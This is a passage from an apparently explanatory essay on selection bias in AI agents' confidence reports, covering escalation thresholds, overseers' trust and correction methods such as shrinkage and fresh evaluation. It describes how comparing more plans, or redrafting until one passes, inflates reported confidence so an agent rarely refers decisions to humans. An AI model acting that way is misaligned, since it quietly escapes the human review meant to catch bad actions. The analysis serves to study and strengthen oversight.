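*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) names this effect after the satisficer, someone who accepts a good enough option without looking for the best. The effect arises whenever someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimated value exceeds a threshold, and Marks considers it more general than the optimizer's curse. An example is the loop Hu and Tang describe, which accepts a harmful change after a lucky measurement.

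With just one plan per incident in the ten-plan example, reports average 60 percent and 60 percent of the plans work, so the averages show no problem. But the engineer acts only on plans whose reports pass a bar of 75 percent. About 9 percent of plans do, and their reports average 80 percent while their true chance of working averages 70 percent. The other 91 percent are underrated by about 1 point on average, which offsets the overrating in the overall average.

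The excess among plans that pass is almost as large with one plan as with ten, but a proposal passes in 9 percent of incidents with one plan and 62 percent with ten.

### How comparing more plans reduces escalation

In many systems, the agent itself checks its reported confidence against an escalation threshold. It must refer the decision to a human if the reported confidence is below the threshold, and otherwise it acts alone.

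*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold by comparing two losses. Referring a case uses human labour, c, whether or not the agent is right. Acting loses nothing if the agent is right and w if it is wrong, so the average loss is w(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent is right. Referral is better when p is below 1 − c/w. If an error loses four times as much as a referral, the threshold is 75 percent. This is the approval rule, since acting instead of referring gains 1 if the action is correct (the labour saved) and loses 3 if it is wrong (4 from the error minus the 1 saved).

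They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence lowers the effective threshold by the same amount, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. An agent that overrates every plan by 10 points, with a threshold of 75, behaves like a calibrated agent with a threshold of 65. Selection also lowers the effective threshold, although the bias it adds isn't constant. In the ten-plan example, a report of 75 is 7.5 points too high and a report of 80 is 10 points too high.

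The table applies both thresholds to the ten-plan example, varying the number of plans. Results are in units per 100 incidents, relative to referring every case to a human who always gets it right.

| Plans compared | Cases referred, threshold 75 | Result, threshold 75 | Cases referred, threshold 90 | Result, threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 percent | −1.8 | 99.6 percent | 0.0 |
| 3 | 75 percent | −4.8 | 99 percent | +0.1 |
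| 10 | 38 percent | −10.7 | 96 percent | +0.3 |
| 100 | Almost none | −3.3 | 67 percent | +2.5 |

With the company's threshold set at 75 percent, an agent that considers one plan refers 91 percent of cases to a human, and one that considers a hundred refers fewer than 1 in 10,000. Considering more plans does improve the chosen plan, but not by nearly enough to justify this drop in referrals. With a hundred plans, the chosen plan's true chance of success averages 74 percent, which is still below the threshold.

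Going from one plan to ten also makes the results worse, although it raises the proposed plan's average true chance of success from 60 to 69 percent. An agent with one plan rarely acts, so its errors do little damage, but with ten it acts on most incidents, using plans that are still not good enough. When the threshold is 90, comparing more plans always helps.

A developer could cause this change by giving the agent a larger planning budget, without altering the escalation rule. It would look like an improvement, since the agent would propose better repairs and interrupt people less.

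An agent that keeps drafting until some plan passes would never refer anything to a human. In the example, it would need about 11 drafts on average, and the plans it acted on would work 70 percent of the time. The agent could do this without trying to avoid oversight, for instance if someone who wanted it to be careful told it to find a plan with at least 75 percent confidence.

### Assessing the same plan again

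Assessing a single plan repeatedly has a similar effect. Suppose a plan's true chance of success is 60 percent and the agent's estimates have a standard error of 8 points. A single estimate reaches 75 percent about 3 percent of the time. If the agent makes ten independent estimates and uses the highest, it reaches 75 percent about 27 percent of the time.

A model that rereads the same logs will probably repeat some of its mistakes, so its ten readings won't be independent. If all ten share half of their error variance, the plan passes about 17 percent of the time, which is still more than five times the rate for a single reading.

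Suppose a plan works 90 percent of the time, and an agent must refer it to the engineer if any of ten independent estimates of its success rate falls below 75 percent. By symmetry with the earlier case, the agent refers this good plan 27 percent of the time. These referrals waste the engineer's time, but the opposite rule, which approves a plan if any estimate is high enough, lets bad plans through. Where failures are serious, unnecessary referrals are the more acceptable mistake.

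*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an agent that keeps updating an estimate of its eventual success while it writes an answer. It hands over to another agent when the expected loss from continuing exceeds the expected loss from handing over. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy is a threshold that changes over time. Unlike repeated checks against a constant threshold, this policy accounts for what the agent may learn from later estimates.

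A common design is to take a second look only when the first falls short. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents models that answer at once if their confidence is at least 90 percent and otherwise reason at length first. This rechecks confidence estimates that are low by chance but not those that are high by chance. However, the longer reasoning may add real information. On the developer's own benchmark of 7,800 computational questions, the largest model answered 39 percent at once and was right on 96 percent of those. On the rest, reasoning raised its accuracy from 57 to 93 percent. Its final answer also combines both looks, with a quarter of the weight on the first, instead of keeping whichever is more confident.

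### How agents with escalation thresholds set them

Companies already use confidence to decide when an agent should hand over to a person. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes an agent that transfers a conversation when a situation falls outside its routines, when it can't retrieve the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its proposed reply. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that operates the same screens as a support operator. A second model, trained on feedback about past runs, estimates confidence, and a controller acts only if the estimate exceeds a calibrated threshold. In a trial with about 15,000 customers in each group, operators spent 39 percent less time actively working, and support quality did not fall.

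In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) set a confidence threshold for accepting decisions from an assistant that handles price quotes for a sales team. After each customer message, the assistant decides whether to commit, commit with conditions or hold. The model assigns a probability to each option, and its confidence is the highest of the three. Using 300 simulated sales episodes, Liu and Du chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10 percent of the accepted decisions were wrong. For the decision to commit, that threshold was 73.9 percent.

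This threshold already accounts for the selection involved in picking the highest of three probabilities, because the assistant made the same selection in the episodes used to set it. On new simulated episodes, 10.6 percent of the commit decisions the assistant settled alone were wrong, close to the target. It settled 38 percent of all decisions alone and passed 19.5 percent to the salesperson. The remaining 42.5 percent went to a manager under fixed rules, for example because the discount was too large. Inflated confidence can't get a decision past rules like these, because they don't use confidence.

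The assistant also has a larger model that reviews uncertain decisions. The larger model's threshold came out at 99.7 percent, so it settled only 1.5 percent of commit decisions and made little difference.

Other recent work also sets thresholds on single outputs. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses one answer and one stated confidence for each multiple-choice question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ask for one prediction per case. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) have a small model propose one action at each step of a simulated household task, and pass the step to a larger model if the small one is too uncertain. They used 100 runs to choose a threshold that would call the larger model a target number of times per run.

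These thresholds suit systems that use one output per case. If a developer later lets the system generate ten outputs and keep the most confident, the old threshold no longer means what it did in testing. Piatrashyn and colleagues met a version of this problem, though the effect was small in their experiments. They set their threshold on runs in which the small model took every step. When the larger model took over some steps, the small model faced different situations afterwards, which changed the distribution of its uncertainty.

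A model may also have its own threshold for referring decisions, one that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would refer half of its cases. It was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 92 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, and two models were so cautious that the estimate was above 100. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as a referral raised its correct choices only from 62 to 64 percent. When it also used extended reasoning, it chose correctly 79 percent of the time.

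Training the same model on worked examples of the cost calculation worked much better. It then chose correctly in nearly every case, including in a field it hadn't been trained on. But the model took the accuracy figure from its prompt. When the prompt didn't give one, the model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and then did the arithmetic correctly. An agent trained this way would apply the rule in the same way to its own inflated estimate, so teaching it when to escalate doesn't solve the problem if that estimate is wrong.

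### What selection does to a threshold

Two papers from October 2026 tested what happens when developers calibrate on single outputs and then select from several. Zhuang and colleagues used one of their models as a verifier, which rates each answer's probability of being correct. Of the single answers it rated between 80 and 90 percent, 92 percent were correct. When the system generated 32 candidates and kept the one with the highest rating, only 78 percent of the answers in that range were correct.

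The verifier was a little underconfident before selection and overconfident after it, although the model was the same. Suppose a right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −4, so the approval rule requires 80 percent confidence. The results for single answers suggest that accepting an answer would be worth +0.6 on average, but for selected answers the average would be −0.1.

This comparison of selected and unselected outputs at the same reported level is close to the measurement missing from the studies of stated confidence. However, it concerns a verifier marking finished answers, and the figures come from the model's developer. The verifier's probabilities also come from the model's internal scores, not from a number it writes, and Liu and Du found that written confidence was much worse calibrated than internal scores from the same model.

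Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested thresholds that come with a statistical guarantee. The procedure uses a set of marked solutions to school maths problems to find a score above which, with 90 percent confidence, the share of wrong solutions stays below a target. If it can't find one, the system accepts nothing. The guarantee assumes that new solutions resemble the marked ones, which was no longer true when Balaji let the system generate 32 solutions and keep the one with the highest score. Only four combinations of model and score produced thresholds in this test, and in three of them the error rate among accepted solutions was 12 to 52 percent above the target.

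The usual measure of reliability didn't reveal this. It counts how often the procedure issues a threshold that misses the target. That rate stayed below the permitted 10 percent because the procedure mostly issued no threshold. With a target of 10 percent errors, the procedure needs at least 51 marked solutions above the threshold without a single mistake, and Balaji had only 67 to 158 problems per model. Even without selection, this type of guarantee can reveal little about the thresholds that the procedure does issue. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a threshold in only 0.4 percent of trials, and 69 percent of those thresholds missed the target, mostly by a small margin.

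*Proxy Confidence* (2026) ranks an agent's actions by confidence instead of applying a fixed threshold. It accepts only the most confident fraction and refers the rest, which improved the accuracy of accepted actions on every dataset in the paper. When a reviewer could check only one action per task, checking the one with the lowest confidence repaired a planted error 92 percent of the time on one dataset, compared with 42 percent for a random check.

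Ranking cases by confidence, and letting the agent act alone only in a fixed top fraction, keeps the escalation rate from collapsing when the agent compares more plans. In the ten-plan example, a one-plan agent with a threshold of 75 acts alone in 9 percent of cases. If the ten-plan agent also acted alone in only its most confident 9 percent, the plans it carried out would work about 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the one-plan agent. A 75 percent success rate is about break-even at the stakes assumed here, but that is a coincidence, because the fraction doesn't take costs into account. On a run of unusually hard incidents, the most confident 9 percent could all be plans that the engineer ought to reject.

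## How selected reports distort trust

An engineer who works with the repair agent for a few months will form a view of how far to believe its reports. Her trust is warranted if she relies on them as much as the agent's past accuracy on chosen plans justifies. In the ten-plan example, proposals reported at 77 percent work 68.5 percent of the time, so she should treat the next report of 77 percent as 68.5 percent. She trusts the agent too much if she believes the full 77 percent, and too little if she ignores the number, because a plan reported at 77 percent still works more often than one reported at 65 percent.

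She can also trust the agent's choices without trusting its numbers. If she stops using the agent because she notices that its reports are too high, she loses the almost 9 points of real success gained by comparing ten plans. She could instead subtract the excess from the reports and keep using the agent.

### Why a sincere agent can look dishonest

Suppose the developers test the repair agent by carrying out 100 plans drawn at random from its lists. Its estimates average 60 percent and about 60 of the plans work, so the agent passes. In service, it proposes only its top-rated plans. Over the first 100 incidents, the estimates it reports average 77.4 percent but only 69 of the repairs work, even though the agent has not changed since the test. A stricter test might not have helped, because the agent in the example with familiar and unfamiliar faults is perfectly calibrated across options,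 and its chosen plans still work less often than it estimates.

The engineer knows that the agent passed, so she looks for an explanation. She may suspect that it exaggerates to get its plans approved, or that it judges real faults less well than test faults. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the agent exaggerates by about 9 points and a 90 percent chance that its reports are accurate. A result of 69 successes in 100 is about 6.5 times as likely if the agent exaggerates than if its reports are accurate, so by Bayes's rule her suspicion should rise to 42 percent. Another 100 incidents with the same result would raise it to 82 percent.

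Her arithmetic is correct, but she has overlooked the possibility that the agent is sincere and its reports are inflated by selection. A sincere agent that picks the highest of ten noisy estimates is as likely to produce 69 successes in 100 as an agent that exaggerates. If she had divided the other 90 percent of her belief equally between accurate reports and sincere reports inflated by selection, her suspicion of exaggeration would have risen only to 16 percent. It would have levelled off at 18 percent however many repairs she watched, because she can't distinguish exaggeration from selection by outcomes alone and would need the agent's log of raw estimates.

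Selection doesn't explain every shortfall. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence was 34 to 55 points too high in reviews of finished patches that hadn't been selected from a set of alternatives, so an engineer who sees a gap that large shouldn't attribute it to the comparison of ten plans.

### When the agent and the engineer start from different priors

So far the engineer has compared the repair agent's reports with outcomes. She may also compare them with her own opinion of the plan, and the agent can then look overconfident even if it reasons perfectly. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, argued that rational agents with differing priors tend to be overoptimistic about their chances of success. People with different priors, or starting beliefs, can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree.

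1. The agent and the engineer have different priors, so they rate some plans differently even after seeing the same evidence.
2. Neither is more optimistic in general. Over all the candidate plans, the agent's rating is above the engineer's about as often as it is below.
3. The agent proposes the plan it rates highest.
4. A plan is more likely to come top of the agent's list if the agent rates it higher than the engineer does.
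5. The engineer will therefore tend to think that the agent has overrated the plan it proposes.

The first three steps are assumptions and the other two follow from them. If the two sets of ratings also vary equally widely, a short proof gives the average difference a definite sign:

agent's rating of its choice = agent's highest rating, because that is how it chose;

agent's highest rating = engineer's highest rating, on average, because their ratings follow the same distribution;

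engineer's highest rating ≥ engineer's rating of the agent's choice, because no plan on her list is above her highest.

Suppose the agent and the engineer each rate ten plans, and both sets of ratings average 60 percent with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, as the agent's estimates did before. If the correlation between the two sets is one half, the agent's top rating averages 77.4 percent, and the engineer rates the same plan at 68.7 percent on average. These figures match the earlier ones, but here 68.7 is only her opinion and may not be the rate at which the repairs work. If she proposed her own favourite instead, she would rate it at 77.4 on average and the agent would rate it at 68.7, so each would find the other overconfident.

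The engineer can't conclude from this disagreement that she is right. She would see the same 8.7-point difference if the agent's prior matched the real faults, if hers did, or if the truth lay somewhere between. About 77 in 100 of the agent's proposals will work if the agent is right, and about 69 if she is. She can use the outcomes of approved repairs to find out, but she would need roughly 200 of them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between those two rates.

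Before waiting for 200 repairs, she can check whether the agent has evidence that she lacks. If it rates a restart highly because it has found an error message she hasn't read, she should raise her own estimate once she reads the message. Van den Steen's argument applies only to the disagreement that remains when both have the same evidence.

Different priors also affect how the agent and the engineer explain a failure. Van den Steen showed that the same mechanism leads agents to credit their own choice of action when they succeed and to blame outside factors when they fail. An agent that gave the restart a 77 percent chance has more reason than the engineer to suspect another cause, such as a network fault during the repair. This may sound like an excuse to her, but it follows from what the agent believed beforehand. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), an earlier version of the argument,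 adds that these biases hinder learning. If the agent attributes failures to outside causes, it has less reason to lower its opinion of restarts.

More data may not solve this. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, derived a similar effect for the precision of an estimate. A Bayesian agent gives more weight to information it considers precise, so information whose precision it overestimates gets too much weight. The agent therefore tends to overestimate the precision of its final estimate, and this overestimate tends to grow as it gets more data.

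### How people judge the options they choose

Evidence suggests that most people, probably including overseers, don't instinctively allow for the effect of selection. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, reports four studies in which students and managers generally behaved as if they were unaware that an overestimated option is more likely to be chosen.

*Curb Your Enthusiasm*, an article from Feiler's employer, the Tuck School of Business, describes two of the experiments. In one, people read the listing sheets of recently sold houses, chose the house they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. Their estimates were significantly too high compared with their estimates for single houses assigned to them at random. The random houses serve the same purpose as the randomly drawn plans in the experiment proposed earlier for AI agents.

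In the other experiment, people overestimated the houses they later chose before they had chosen them, so a wish to justify the choice afterwards can't explain the result. Tong and colleagues also found that the overestimate grew when the options were closer in value, people were more uncertain about the values, or there were more options. The formula for the selection gap predicts all of this.

The Tuck article shows how an inflated estimate can do harm even when the choice is sensible. A manager estimates demand for five possible products at between 35,000 and 58,000 units, launches the one with the highest estimate, and plans production, finance and marketing for 58,000. She has probably picked a good product but will probably make too many units. Similarly, an engineer who approves a repair at 77 percent might send the backup team home.

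People can also become overconfident while considering a single option. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) asked entrepreneurs in Korea and the United States whether they would commit to a hypothetical venture, either a laundry additive or a surface material for wooden furniture. The participants read four items about distribution, market size, production and promotion. The researchers had written and pretested each item to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the venture.

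The participants nevertheless read the neutral items as supporting whichever decision they were leaning towards. On average they rated the items 1.43 points from neutral in that direction, out of a possible 4. Their confidence rose from 31.5 after the introduction to 53.1 at the final decision, on a scale where zero meant no preference and 100 meant certainty. Those who distorted the items more tended to gain more confidence. The participants weren't aware of the distortion, since their ratings of their own bias were unrelated to the distortion that Boyle and colleagues measured.

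The study was small, with 68 participants after the researchers excluded 31, and had no comparison group. Distortion and confidence were correlated, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. The effect resembles the rise in confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found when a model could see its earlier answer. It isn't a selection gap, because the participants weren't picking the highest of several estimates.

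It does suggest a risk for an overseer reviewing a proposal. If the engineer sees "77 percent likely to work" before she opens the logs, she already has a leading option, and she may read ambiguous logs as support for it. Her review would then raise her confidence in the proposal without adding much information. Boyle and colleagues didn't test this with AI reports, but they cite an earlier experiment in which distortion dropped substantially when people had evaluated each item before seeing it as part of a decision. By the same logic, the engineer should read the logs before the agent's number.

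### Learning from a selected record

With experience, the engineer can check the agent's reports against a record of past repairs, but that record contains only the plans that the agent chose and someone approved. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) tested how well people learn from such a record.

In their laboratory experiment, a project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Participants saw one die and decided whether to invest. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so investing was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 29.4 percent. If the visible die shows s, that chance is (s² − s)/200, which is 28 percent for an 8 and 36 percent for a 9. A risk-neutral investor who works out the odds therefore invests only on a 9 or 10.

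Participants knew the rules, but they also saw the results of projects that the two other members of their group had invested in. Those members had each seen a different die. Suppose they invested whenever their own die showed at least 6. A participant with a 6 would then find that 30 percent of the past projects with a 6 on her die had succeeded, which is just enough to justify investing. The true chance is 15 percent. The record overstates it because it includes only projects where one of the dice she couldn't see was high.

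Barron and colleagues compared four versions of the record, with 48 participants in each. The table gives the share of the ten possible die values on which participants invested in the last five rounds. Someone who worked out the odds correctly would have invested on 20 percent of the values in every version.

| Record that participants saw | Prediction if they ignore selection | Observed |
|---|---|---|
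| All projects, including those nobody invested in | 20 percent | 28 percent |
| Only projects that others had invested in | 50 percent | 36 percent |
| The same, with one member replaced by a computer that invested only in successes | 58 percent | 42 percent |
| Only projects that others had invested in, with everyone seeing the same die | 20 percent | 29 percent |

Seeing only the selected projects raised investment by 8 points, about a quarter of the rise that complete neglect of selection would produce. A second experiment, held online, found much stronger neglect. Besides making the investment decisions, each participant chose among lotteries with stated odds. One set of lotteries used the true odds of the projects and another used the misleading odds suggested by the record. If A, T and M are the numbers of die values on which a participant invested in the project task, the true-odds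 lotteries and the misleading-odds lotteries, then

(M − A) / (M − T)

equals 1 for someone who handles the selection correctly and 0 for someone who ignores it. Because each person serves as their own comparison, a taste for risk can't account for the result. The average in the main condition, with about 200 participants, was −0.09. Making success easier, with a required total of 17, raised the average to 0.26. People did better when only two dice determined success, but many still took the record at face value.

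People in both experiments allowed too little for selection, though by different amounts. They did so despite knowing exactly how the projects worked, and an engineer knows far less than that about how her agent chooses.

The other rows of the table also apply to her work. In the ten-plan example, her record shows proposed repairs working 68.7 percent of the time, while the agent's drafts in general work 60 percent of the time. If the agent is offline one night and she picks a plan of the same general sort herself, the record will make her too optimistic. A better agent would widen this gap, as the all-knowing computer did in the experiment. Halving the agent's errors would raise the success rate of proposed repairs to 71 percent, while its drafts in general would still work 60 percent of the time. Figures from another team whose senior engineers veto the weakest proposals would mislead her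 in the same way, because that team's success rate reflects the vetoes as well as the agent.

The last row shows when a selected record is harmless. If everyone sees the same die, the others' decisions depend only on what the participant can see, so the past projects with her number are a fair sample. An engineer has a fair sample only if she can sort past repairs by everything that influenced the agent's choice.

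### Discounts learned from outcomes

Past proposals are a suitable guide to the agent's next one as long as the agent keeps choosing in the same way. After enough repairs, the engineer will notice that reports run about 8.7 points too high. The simplest response is to subtract 8.7 points from every report.

Suppose the developers then give the agent a larger planning budget, so it compares a hundred plans instead of ten. Its average report rises to 88.4 percent. The engineer subtracts 8.7 points and expects 79.7 percent, but the repairs work 74.2 percent of the time. Her discount now removes only about 60 percent of the excess. The table compares her fixed discount with one that halves each report's distance from 60 percent.

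| Plans compared | Average report | After a flat discount of 8.7 | After halving the distance from 60 | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| 10 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| 100 | 88.4 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 74.2 |

Even with ten plans, the flat discount is right only on average. It lowers a report of 90 to 81.3, but plans with that report work 75 percent of the time. It lowers a report of 70 to 61.3, but those plans work 65 percent of the time. The engineer would therefore trust the agent too much when it is most confident and too little when it is least confident.

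The level-dependent discount is better but much harder to learn from experience. After about 200 repairs, the engineer has a good chance of detecting that reports are too high on average. She would need about 1,500 to have the same chance of detecting that the discount should grow with the report, because most of the agent's reports fall within a fairly narrow range and each outcome is only a success or a failure. At one incident a day, that would take about four years, and the developers would probably have replaced the agent by then.

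A discount that varies with the reported confidence doesn't always stay accurate when the number of plans changes, either. It does here because each plan's estimate contains everything the agent knows about that plan. It doesn't in the example with familiar and unfamiliar faults, where an engineer who has watched the agent compare ten plans learns to read 90 percent as 74 and 40 percent as 17. If the developers cut the agent back to one plan to save computing costs, its raw reports become correct, but she continues to discount them. Her adjusted figures then average about 46 percent for repairs that work 65 percent of the time.

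### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of this learning comes from plans that went ahead. The record never includes outcomes for the other nine candidate plans or for proposals the engineer turns down.

Experience therefore corrects overestimates far more readily than underestimates. If the agent overrates a type of repair, it proposes that repair often and everyone can see the failures. It rarely proposes a repair it underrates, so the successes that would have raised its estimate don't happen. The engineer's trust is corrected unevenly for the same reason. If she trusts the agent too much, she approves bad plans and sees them fail, but if she trusts it too little, she never learns that the good plans she rejected would have worked.

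Too little trust can become permanent. Suppose the engineer requires a raw report of at least 90 percent, as in the approval example. The developers then fix the agent so that it reports corrected estimates, which almost never get that high. If nobody tells her about the fix, she will reject almost every proposal, so her record will stop growing and keep describing the old agent.

Sometimes the outcome of a rejected plan becomes known anyway, for example when a colleague later does the same restart by hand. But the colleague presumably had a reason to think it would work, so these cases are also a selected sample.

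## Ways to correct the number

The engineer can learn from outcomes how much to discount the agent's reports, but that takes hundreds of repairs. Several other methods work sooner. Each is meant to produce a corrected estimate, one that equals the average outcome of plans chosen in the same way.

### Shrinking estimates towards the average plan

Shrinkage moves each raw estimate part of the way towards the success rate of an average plan. In the ten-plan example, this means halving the estimate's distance from 60 percent:

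corrected estimate = 60 + 0.5 × (raw estimate − 60).

Smith and Winkler proposed mixing each estimate with a prior estimate of what such options are worth. The weight on the agent's own estimate is the fraction of the variance in the estimates that comes from true differences between plans. With a weight of 0.5 and a prior estimate of 60 percent, the average report falls from 77.4 percent to 68.7 percent. If the agent judges some kinds of plan less accurately than others, each kind needs its own weight, and the agent has to apply the correction before choosing.

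Shrinkage requires the average true chance, the spread of the true chances and the size of the errors. Empirical Bayes estimates the first two from the ratings. It uses the average rating as an estimate of the average true chance, and subtracts the error variance from the variance of the ratings to estimate the variance of the true chances. *Valuing Winners* tests a version of this method and warns that it is unreliable with few options and can underrate an option that is far better than the rest.

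A list of ten ratings is too short to estimate the variance of the true chances reliably. In the ten-plan example, that variance is 64, but an estimate from one list has a standard error of about 60. In roughly one incident in eight, the ratings are so close together that the method attributes all the differences to error and gives every plan the same corrected chance. Pooling the lists from 100 incidents reduces the standard error to about 6.

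The size of the errors is harder to find. The agent could rate the same plan several times and measure how much the ratings vary, but this would miss any mistake it makes every time.

The shape of the prior also matters. The usual empirical Bayes correction assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution, and it isn't guaranteed to work if they don't. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) simulated selecting the American neighbourhoods with the best estimated economic mobility. Uncorrected estimates for the selected neighbourhoods were severely biased in many areas, and the correction reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

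### Why the number of plans drops out

Suppose the agent drafts one plan on Monday and rates it at 77 percent. On Tuesday it drafts ten plans and rates the best one at 77 percent. Shrinkage turns both numbers into 68.5 percent, even though Tuesday's seems to need a larger correction because the agent chose that plan from ten. Dawid (1994) raised this puzzle in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference*. As Senn (2008) describes it, Bayesian conclusions about a treatment appear to be the same whether or not someone chose it for its extreme result.

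In the ten-plan example, 68.5 percent is correct on both days. The plans are independent, so the nine lower ratings on Tuesday add no information about the top-rated plan. The number of plans matters only because a longer list tends to produce a higher top rating, and shrinkage reduces higher ratings by more points.

Efron (2011) treats the same puzzle in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*. Tweedie's formula makes the correction without an explicit prior. If the errors are normal with variance d², then

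corrected estimate = raw estimate + d² × (slope of log f at the raw estimate),

where f is the density of raw estimates across all candidate plans. In the ten-plan example, f is a normal curve with mean 60 and variance 128, so the slope is −(estimate − 60)/128. Multiplying by 64 takes off half the distance from 60, as before. The agent could estimate f from a log of all its past ratings, although very high ratings are rare and the curve is hardest to estimate there.

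The answer to this puzzle depends heavily on how the statistician specifies the prior. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains that with a fixed prior, the results for nine treatments give no information about the tenth. If the statistician is unsure of the prior and puts a second prior on it, the other results become relevant, which partly restores the intuition that selection matters.

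For a repair agent, the second prior could represent the difficulty of the fault. Suppose the plans' average true chance of success varies from fault to fault, following a normal distribution with a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 8 points. If the agent rates a single plan at 77, the corrected estimate is 71.3 percent, because the high rating may mean that the fault is easy. If 77 is the highest of ten ratings that average 60, the corrected estimate is 68.5 percent, because the other nine suggest that the fault is not especially easy.

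### Can anyone justify the prior?

For an unfamiliar kind of fault, there may be no record of how often such repairs work, so any prior could be arbitrary. A common default is to treat every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Suppose the agent does this and tries each of ten plans in two simulated runs. Bayes's rule then gives any plan that succeeds in both runs an estimated success rate of 75 percent. If every plan actually works half the time, at least one of the ten will succeed in both runs about 94 times in 100, and the agent will report 75 percent because it started from a bad prior, even though it applied Bayes's rule correctly.

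More data about the plans on the list doesn't fully answer this objection. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, points out that a prior can be vague about one drug's effect and still be very precise about how effects are distributed across drugs. Checking a normal prior empirically would take dozens, if not hundreds or thousands, of true effects. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, people's priors are generally wider than the true distribution, so Bayesian estimates keep some of the bias. Its suggested remedy is also to put a second prior on the first.

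An engineer who takes 77 percent at face value to avoid choosing a prior is still using a shrinkage fraction of 1, which would be right only if the agent made no errors or if the plans' true chances were spread out without limit. A rough prior is probably closer to the truth. Other ways of choosing a plan also favour lucky options. For instance, if she picks the plan that looks good under the largest number of different assumptions, she will tend to overestimate that number.

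She may not need an exact prior either. Suppose she accepts 60 percent as the average but doesn't know how much the plans' true chances of success vary. A rating of 77 stays above an approval threshold of 75 only if the shrinkage fraction is at least 15/17, or 88 percent. With errors of 8 points, the true chances would need a standard deviation of about 22 points. If she thinks they vary less than that, she can turn the plan down without estimating exactly how much they vary.

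These replies work best for familiar kinds of repair, where people can at least argue about the average and the spread. They are weak for a fault nobody has seen before, because even the 60 percent figure would be a guess, and a 10-point error in it would shift the corrected estimate by 5 points.

### Shared errors

Shrinkage has more trouble with errors that all the plans on a list share, because these don't change the spread of the ratings.

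Hu and Tang derive the correction for this case. Suppose again that half of the repair agent's error variance is common to all ten plans and that the average true chance is known to be 60 percent. Their formula then gives

corrected estimate = 60 + 0.67 × (estimate − list average) + 0.15 × (list average − 60).

If the ten ratings average 70, only 1.5 of the extra 10 points count as real, compared with 5 for a single plan. When the ratings share an error, the correction therefore depends on the number of plans, because averaging over more plans cancels out the individual differences and leaves mostly the shared error.

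A high list average could also mean that the fault is easy to fix. If the difficulty of faults varies as much as the agent's shared errors do, about 5 of the 10 points come from an easier fault, on average. The list can't show whether a particular night's high ratings come from an easy fault or a misread log.

Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops had this problem. They used each loop's own test results to estimate how much of a new instruction's lead over its rivals was real, then shrank the lead to match. Across 151 runs with 16 test items, this reduced the average overstatement of the gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. But when the loops simply adopted the highest scorer, the average error in the corrected gains still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across individual settings. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the first rewrites were real improvements, and too little on Banking77 and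 GSM8K. Hu and Tang explain that all the candidates in a round are compared with the same instruction and share the error in its score, so comparing them with one another doesn't reveal that error.

### Scoring the winner on fresh evidence

A fresh evaluation assesses the chosen plan using evidence that played no part in choosing it, and it needs no prior. If the agent picks a plan because it did well in some simulated runs, the agent can run that plan again on new simulated failures and report only the new result, which the plan's earlier luck doesn't affect.

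Hu and Tang tested this with an audit set, test items that the loop never used for selection. They used it to score the loop's starting instruction and the one it had reached after 19 rounds. With 64 items, that took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop could use to compare candidates. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the reported gain in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error, so it includes both bias and scatter.

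| How the gain was estimated | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection items, the 64-item audit removed the average bias and cut the error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the true gain in those runs averaged 6.2 points, so a single audit could still be wrong by as much as the gain it measured. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. With 256 selection items, the loop's own score had a smaller error than even the 128-item audit, because its bias was small and it used more data.

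The repair agent would face similar limits. If its chosen plan works 68.7 percent of the time, an estimate of that rate from 64 new runs has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 540 runs, which may be too slow during an outage.

In this illustration, the agent could get a more accurate estimate from the same 64 runs by averaging the fresh result with the shrunken estimate. Their errors are about the same size. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of about 4 points. Averaging the fresh result with the raw estimate would bring back part of the selection gap.

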